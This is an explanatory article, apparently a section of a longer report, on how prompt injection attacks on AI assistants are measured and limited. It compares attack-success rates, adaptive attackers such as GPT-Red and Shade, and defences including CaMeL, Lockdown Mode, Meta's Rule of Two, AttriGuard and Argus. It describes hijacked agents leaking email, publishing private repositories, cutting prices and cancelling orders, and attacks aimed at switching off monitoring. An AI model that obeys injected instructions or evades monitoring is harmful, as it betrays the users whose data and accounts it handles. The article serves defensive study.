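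OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, reports that the model scored 1.000 against known attacks in connectors. OpenAI says in the card that its tests for web search and function calls (tool calls to a developer's own software) have largely the same format but use stronger attacks. A model can therefore score 1.000 on connectors and noticeably less on function calls even if connectors are no safer. The older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998 on the connector test, which left almost no room to measure progress. OpenAI dropped both kinds of test from the Astra card because recent models had saturated them.

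### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt protects a user less if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the result of one has no effect on the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.2%, the chance is 3.0% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000.

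Opus 5's reported rate after 15 attempts is lower, at 2.0%, which implies a rate of about 0.13% per attempt under the formula. But that estimate is reliable only if every attempt had the same chance of success, and in a benchmark with many scenarios, some are much easier to attack than others. The table shows three invented benchmarks in which a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time on average.

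| How the 0.2% arises | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario gives the attacker a 0.2% chance each time | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| In 2% of scenarios, each attempt has a 10% chance; the others are safe | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| One scenario in 500 always fails; the others are safe | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the last row, extra attempts don't help the attacker, because the attacker has either already won the scenario or can never win it. When scenarios differ in this way, using the average success rate in the formula overstates the risk from repeated attempts.

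In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, repeated attacks succeeded much less often than the single-attempt rate would predict. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 95% by the 15th attempt and nearly 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

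The formula can also understate the danger because it doesn't account for an attacker who sees why one attempt failed and improves the next. Levi did this with Noma's GitHub issue, trying several variations before one worked.

If an attacker sends the same email to many people and 10,000 assistants read it, each with a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. This average holds even if the results are linked, for example because all the assistants run on the same model. But the total becomes less predictable, so one email might fail everywhere and another might succeed hundreds of times.

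### Rewording an attack that failed

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much an attack's wording affects its success. They gave an agent an invented secret with instructions to protect it, then had the agent summarise a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the attacker's version of the page but not after reading a harmless version.

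Ten types of openly worded attack failed against OpenAI's GPT-4o in all 20 trials of each. When the researchers presented the same request as a routine part of the task, the most effective versions succeeded in every trial. Removing the instruction to protect the secret made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4o treated the attacker's text as part of the task without checking it against that instruction.

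The researchers also rewrote one of the successful attacks in five ways. On average the new versions worked 52% of the time, but their individual success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried three of the five would succeed about 96% of the time.

The formula would give only 89% for three attempts at 52%. The published figures fit a set of five wordings in which two always worked, one worked 60% of the time, and two never worked. An attacker who picked one of these at random and sent it three times would succeed about 59% of the time, because repeating a wording that never works doesn't help. Using a different wording for each of the three attempts would raise the chance to 96%, even though the average success rate per attempt is still 52%.

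Finding a new disguise that worked was much harder than rewording a known one. The researchers invented 13 disguises from scratch, and all of them failed across a total of 130 trials.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the other five models Rahman and Kim tested were small. ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, for reasons they could not determine. Their experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed against current assistants. It does show that a model with a 0% attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks can still be seriously vulnerable to the same attacks when they are reworded.

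### Attackers that adapt

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, whereas an adaptive test lets the attacker change the attacks in response to the model's behaviour. Fixed tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they tend to make models look more resistant than they are, because developers can train a model on known attacks and nobody revises the attacks that fail.

OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-Red, as an adaptive attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the model trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI uses it only internally.

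GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the competition, while people had found one in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts either side made, and a program can make far more than a person. The comparison best shows what a patient attacker with a large budget could find.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside a benchmark. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. The attack made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

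OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. This seems to have worked well, but it makes the company's own figures harder to interpret, because GPT-Red helped both to train the models and to test them. Gray Swan's benchmark provides a partial check. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's indirect test and about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two tests count success differently, so the factors aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the improvement, though perhaps not all, carries over to other people's attacks.

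The contrast between fixed and adaptive tests is clearest in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that anyone can download. In about 1,500 test episodes per model, Reflection first planted the same message in the material that agents read. Beam followed it about 3% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. A short instruction to ignore commands in tool results cut Beam's rate to 0.3% or less.

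Gray Swan then tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade eventually found one that did. Reflection warns that its fixed test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Gray Swan's benchmark falls between these two types. Its attacks are harder than average because each has already worked on some model. Against Opus 4.5, for example, 2.5% of the collected attacks succeeded, compared with 0.5% of all attempts in the original competition. But OpenAI used a version with 1,810 attacks from early 2026, none of which had been adapted to Astra.

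A benchmark built from collected attacks also becomes easier over time. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models so they could improve those models. If it does the same after later rounds, developers may train new models on attacks similar to those in the benchmark. Gray Swan has continued to hold new rounds, which should help keep the benchmark useful.

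### Why the rates do not rank the companies

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% both describe 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, but they don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's model is four times safer. The companies published the figures about six weeks apart, and the gap could come from differences in the selection of attacks, the safeguards or the setting for how long the model reasons. The figures also don't cover the products people use, which add their own filters, link checks and approval requests.

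The choice of attacker can also favour one company's models. Gray Swan used Claude models as targets when training the version of Shade that was used on Beam, and Reflection advises caution in comparing models on Shade's results. An attacker trained against Claude may miss the weaknesses of other models. The same concern applies to GPT-Red, which OpenAI developed by attacking its own models.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model isn't capable enough to carry out the injected instructions. In one of Reflection's tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the injected message only 4.6% of the time, but it completed just 22% of its users' tasks when nobody was attacking it.

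A comparison between two of a company's models is more reliable when the same tester used the same attacks on both. The falls from 5.5% to 2.0% at Anthropic and from 27.0% to 8.5% at OpenAI are therefore good evidence that newer models resist injections better. For comparing companies, the public competition is fairer than the system cards, because the same people attacked every model under the same rules. However, its 13 models all date from 2025, and Google's next model was more resistant. When Gray Swan re-ran its collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

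## Designs that limit what a hijacked assistant can do

Even the most resistant current models sometimes obey an injected instruction, so designers can assume that an attacker already controls the model and limit what it can do. Two of the 2023 demonstrations are good test cases for such limits. In the email attack, a web page made ChatGPT send a stranger a summary of a private email. In the GitHub attack, a web page made it publish private repositories. The email attack required permission to read email and a way to send data out, while the GitHub attack required only permission to change a setting. A defence that stops one attack can therefore fail to stop the other.

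### What an approval request has to show

The most familiar limit is to require the user's approval before the assistant acts. This works only if ordinary software holds the action until the user answers, and if the request shows what is about to happen. In the email attack, the request would have needed to show the whole web address, including the words taken from the email, and who would receive them, rather than just ask to "open a web page". In the GitHub attack, it would have needed to name each repository and warn that anyone could copy the code. The software should take these details from the tool call itself, as Zapier's preview does, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely.

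People also stop reading approval requests that appear too often. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, since they want an assistant to spare them tedious work. He considered letting the system approve low-risk actions, but worried that attackers would look for harmful actions that the system rated as low-risk. Expertise does not protect people much either. In 2025, Willison gave the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who had just fallen for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

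Requiring user approval works well for actions that are rare, serious and easy to recognise, such as making a repository public. It works poorly for web requests, because an agent may open dozens of pages for one task and few users can judge whether an unfamiliar address is safe.

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and read connected accounts. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before actions such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of faults in the test. The rate was higher for critical actions, including 100% for payments and for editing permissions, such as those on shared documents, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

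Changing who can see a repository is much like editing permissions, but the 100% rate may not hold during a prompt injection attack. OpenAI measured these rates as protection against the agent's own mistakes, and the model itself decided when to ask the user. The card does not include how often the model asked when an injection told it not to.

In separate tests with a visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67% when it had to fetch the data first, as in the email attack. An earlier OpenAI agent had done slightly better on both. The tests left out the product's other safeguards, and newer models resist far more attempts, but the results show why the model alone should not decide whether to ask the user.

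OpenAI also added Watch Mode, which paused the agent if the user looked away while it was logged in to a sensitive site such as an email account. This kept the user present but could not ensure that they read what the agent was doing.

### Permissions the assistant never receives

If the assistant's token doesn't allow an action, the service rejects it regardless of what the model has read. This principle, called least privilege, requires no attention from the user once the permissions are set.

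A read-only GitHub token would have stopped the attacker from making the repositories public. A token for a single repository would have protected all the others, but the attacker could still have published that one if the token allowed changes to its settings. The designer can also leave out any tool for changing a repository's visibility. That is enough for a chatbot that can use only the tools on its list, but a coding agent that can run commands could still contact GitHub directly, so its token must also lack permission to change visibility.

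Least privilege protects the mailbox less effectively. A read-only email token stops the assistant from sending or deleting mail, but the 2023 attack only read an email and leaked the summary through a web page. To prevent that, the user would have to give mailbox access and web access to separate assistants.

Researchers have tried to choose permissions automatically for each task. They often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. It measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent still finishes the user's task. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on it with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, attackers succeeded 30.7% of the time. A filter that gives the agent only the tools its task seems to need cut this to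 8.3%, and Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of privileges, cut it to 7.2%. With either defence, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without one.

The attacks that remain hard to stop this way use tools that the task requires. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise something and publish the result. The agent needs the publishing tool, so an attacker only has to change what the agent publishes.

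### Limits on outgoing connections

An assistant that can't contact a stranger's server may read the attacker's instructions and the user's email without revealing anything to the attacker. In 2023 Willison recommended that an assistant handling both private data and untrusted text should call only services that its maker trusts not to pass data on, and should produce no outside links or images. He admitted that these rules seemed to exclude most of what people wanted to build.

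OpenAI now offers something close to this as an option called Lockdown Mode. It announced the mode in February 2026 as a setting for higher-risk users (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). At first it was available only on ChatGPT Enterprise and similar plans, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). In June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones.

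OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gave these terms in early December 2026:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers, and does not fetch them from the web.
- Deep Research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, though it can still use files that the user uploads.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, access the network.

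Lockdown Mode would have stopped the 2023 email attack at its last step, because ChatGPT could not have loaded the attacker's address. It would also have kept ShadowLeak from starting, because that attack needed Deep Research, which the mode disables. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the feature "looks really good to me" and connected it to his three conditions for theft. The mode removes one condition, a way to send data out, but leaves the other two, private data and untrusted text. An injection in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and because of the flaw reported in November, chat data could leak even with the mode on.

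Whether Lockdown Mode would prevent the GitHub attack depends on the account. For personal accounts and small businesses that sign up themselves, it blocks changes made through apps that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them against allowing any change whose effects an attacker might be able to see, and making a repository public is one such change. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers who use Codex need other limits.

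OpenAI writes that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists live browsing, agent mode and deep research among the features users lose, and many people pay for ChatGPT to get those features. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is more convenient but leaves that chat unprotected.

### Willison's two models

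Most outgoing requests are harmless, so blocking every connection stops more than it needs to. A more selective design would let the assistant use its tools while preventing untrusted text from determining what they do. In April 2023, a few weeks before the ChatGPT email demonstration, Willison proposed doing this with two language models.

The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

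1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a label, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, without seeing what it contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction in the email to search for passwords reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search anything. That model can still write a misleading summary, which Willison warned might persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website. He also warned that the display must not load outside images or offer unapproved links. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and because a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat it.

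### How CaMeL follows the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a further weakness in the two-model design and built a system called CaMeL to correct it (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness with their example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

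In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where every value came from and who may read it. It checks those records against a policy before each tool call. Willison traces a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

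1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to it.
2. The interpreter fetches the email, which the policy always allows, and marks it as a possible source of untrusted text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
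5. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses. If so, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

If an attacker wrote the email and included their own address, the quarantined model may well return that address, correctly formatted. The interpreter still stops at step 5 because the address is not on the list. The user then gets an approval request only for this step, where something looks wrong.

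CaMeL would also have stopped both 2023 attacks. If a user asked for a summary of a web page, CaMeL would write a program that fetches the page, summarises it and shows the result. The program would contain no step that reads the mailbox or changes a repository, and text on the page could not add one.

Neither model has to detect an attack for this to work, which is why Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI. The design may also improve privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the contents of the email, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

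### What CaMeL costs

Two of the teams that later proposed alternatives to CaMeL re-tested it on AgentDojo. The first two rows show average results across four standard attack texts, and the last row shows results for a single attack text.

| Test | Model | Attack success without and with CaMeL | Tasks completed without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 38.0% |
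| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 37.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |

The task completion figures in the table come from runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer tasks, with losses ranging from about a third to just over half. It also increased the average task time with Gemini from 11 seconds to 165. These results may somewhat understate how well CaMeL can perform, because both teams were promoting a competing design and the models were not especially good at writing plans as code.

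Under one of the more effective attack texts, the undefended Gemini agent completed 31.3% of its users' tasks, and the agent with CaMeL completed 42.5%. CaMeL therefore helps during an attack, but most users will seldom or never face one, and it makes the agent much less useful when there is no attack.

Someone must also write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary people to think about security policies, because he still struggles with them himself after two decades in the field. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults.

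### Tasks that depend on a stranger's instructions

CaMeL can't carry out a request like "do what this email asks". The privileged model has to write the plan before any model reads the email, but the steps are in the email. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure. The same problem affects an agent that fixes bugs from public GitHub issues, and any investigation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

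He and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests. In their example, a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker needs no trick, since the user has told the agent to do whatever the list contains. The exclusions removed only 4 of the benchmark's 96 user tasks, but such tasks could make up a much larger share of real office work, because much email consists of requests.

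For these tasks, the designer can still limit which actions a stranger's request can trigger. An agent could have permission to add meetings requested by email to the calendar, but not to forward documents or change who can see a repository.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and restricting them so that they cannot carry out arbitrary tasks.

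### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler test for designers on 31 October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could control.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check that validates them.

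Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for theft and a similar rule from Google's Chrome team. It covers the GitHub attack, which Willison's conditions do not, because its last property includes making changes.

Willison (2025), in his blog series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things. He pointed out that this combination can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's text could make an agent delete or corrupt a public project's files. He also recognized that an exception for this combination would spoil the simplicity that makes the rule attractive.

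The rule is also hard to apply to email. An assistant that reads a mailbox already has two of the properties, so under the rule it can't send, delete or look anything up online without supervision. Supervision brings back the approval requests that people stop reading. Even an agent that satisfies the rule can cause a leak, as the coding agents in PixelLeak did.

### Three designs from 2026

Three research teams have tried to keep more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL does. Each reports good results, under quite different conditions.

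AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether text the agent has fetched is causing it to call a tool. Before each call, it runs the model again on a copy of everything the agent has fetched, with commands rewritten as descriptions. An order to send a file, for example, becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send a file. If the model proposes the same call again, the software carries it out. Otherwise, the software blocks the call because the fetched text probably caused it. In the email attack, a user who wanted a page summarised had given ChatGPT no reason to open the mailbox, so the model should not propose that call in the second run. For the same reason, it should not propose the change to the repositories.

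AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, keeps fetched text away from the main agent. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies which pieces of information it needs, such as a name and an address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those pieces. If the worker tries to take an action, another model, which has no access to the fetched text, compares the action with the user's request. Unlike in CaMeL, the main agent can choose its next step after receiving each result.

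Wen and colleagues also measured how often injections succeed when the text is not kept out. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived with the first call and 15.4% of the time when it arrived with the second. Text that enters early stays in the context window and can influence every later decision. An injection can still get through AgentSys, because a name or a summary can contain an instruction and the software checks only that the worker's reply is in a valid data format.

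*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defense that runs in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or contact a server. Argus works out from the user's request which files and servers the task involves. It pauses any attempt to send data elsewhere or to change files outside the working folder, and a small language model judges the unclear cases. If Argus rejects an action, it stops only the program responsible, so the agent can try another way.

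| Design | Test | Attack success without and with the defence | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, four fixed attack texts | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini, one fixed attack text | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| Argus | 126 attack scenarios with real commands, GPT-5.1, five runs each | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% |

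Argus's results look much worse partly because its test was harder. Kashyap and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. On the same scenarios, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and Argus stopped 61.1%. The agent using CaMeL completed only 77.0% of tasks. CaMeL's perfect result on AgentDojo therefore does not extend to an agent that runs commands. One reason may be that some scenarios put the harmful instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts.

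Argus works well against attacks that do something unusual, such as starting an unfamiliar program, but poorly against attacks that look like ordinary work. When the instructions arrived in web pages, files or search results, it left GPT-5.1 vulnerable to 53% to 80% of attacks. It would probably miss the GitHub attack if the user had asked for some work on GitHub, because it checks which server the agent contacts but not what the agent asks that server to do. It also has to run on the same machine as the agent, so a ChatGPT user could not add it to a connector that runs on OpenAI's servers.

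Tests with fixed attack texts make AttriGuard and AgentSys look stronger than they are, so both teams also tried attackers that adapt. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. MELON, a defence that had stopped every fixed attack in this sample, failed in 82% of cases under the same conditions with Gemini. AgentSys let through 2.1% of attacks from an automated attacker, and 6.9% in the banking tasks. These are good results, but neither design offers the guarantee that withholding a permission does.

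### Will better-trained models make limits unnecessary?

The best case for relying on training comes from the tests of Argus. Without any defence, 8.1% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.3% against GPT-5.1. Choosing Claude did more good than adding Argus to GPT-5.1. Training can also avoid the loss of usefulness that strict designs impose. He and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to ignore injections. Attack success fell from about 20% to 0.8%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because the training also taught the model to write tool calls without formatting errors. Newer models score better still, so a user might reasonably object to giving up a third of an assistant's usefulness for a strict design.

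Supporters of hard limits reply that low average success rates hide the attacks that work. When He and colleagues let their automated attacker adapt to the trained Llama model, the attacker succeeded in 24.6% of cases. The 8.1% for Opus 4.7 matches the detailed results only after excluding 15 scenarios in which the attacker tries to switch off the monitoring. The undefended model failed in all 15, and counting them would raise its rate to 19%. Willison criticises filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks and considers even 99% too low for security.

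Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further and argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack at another. Taken literally, this claim seems inconsistent with Argus, which stopped many attacks after they had fooled the model. But resistance to injections can't make up for faults elsewhere, such as the stolen tokens in AskTheCode or the PixelLeak agents' misjudgement. Narrower permissions could have reduced the damage in both cases.

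The sceptics are right about present models, since nobody has shown one that resists every adaptive attacker. Whether a limit is worth keeping also depends on how much useful work it prevents. Most people change a repository's visibility only a few times a year, so there is little reason to give an assistant's access token that power, however good the model becomes. But banning an assistant from acting on the contents of email removes much of what people want from it. As attack rates fall, more users may sensibly accept the risk for a calendar entry while still refusing it for the company's payroll.
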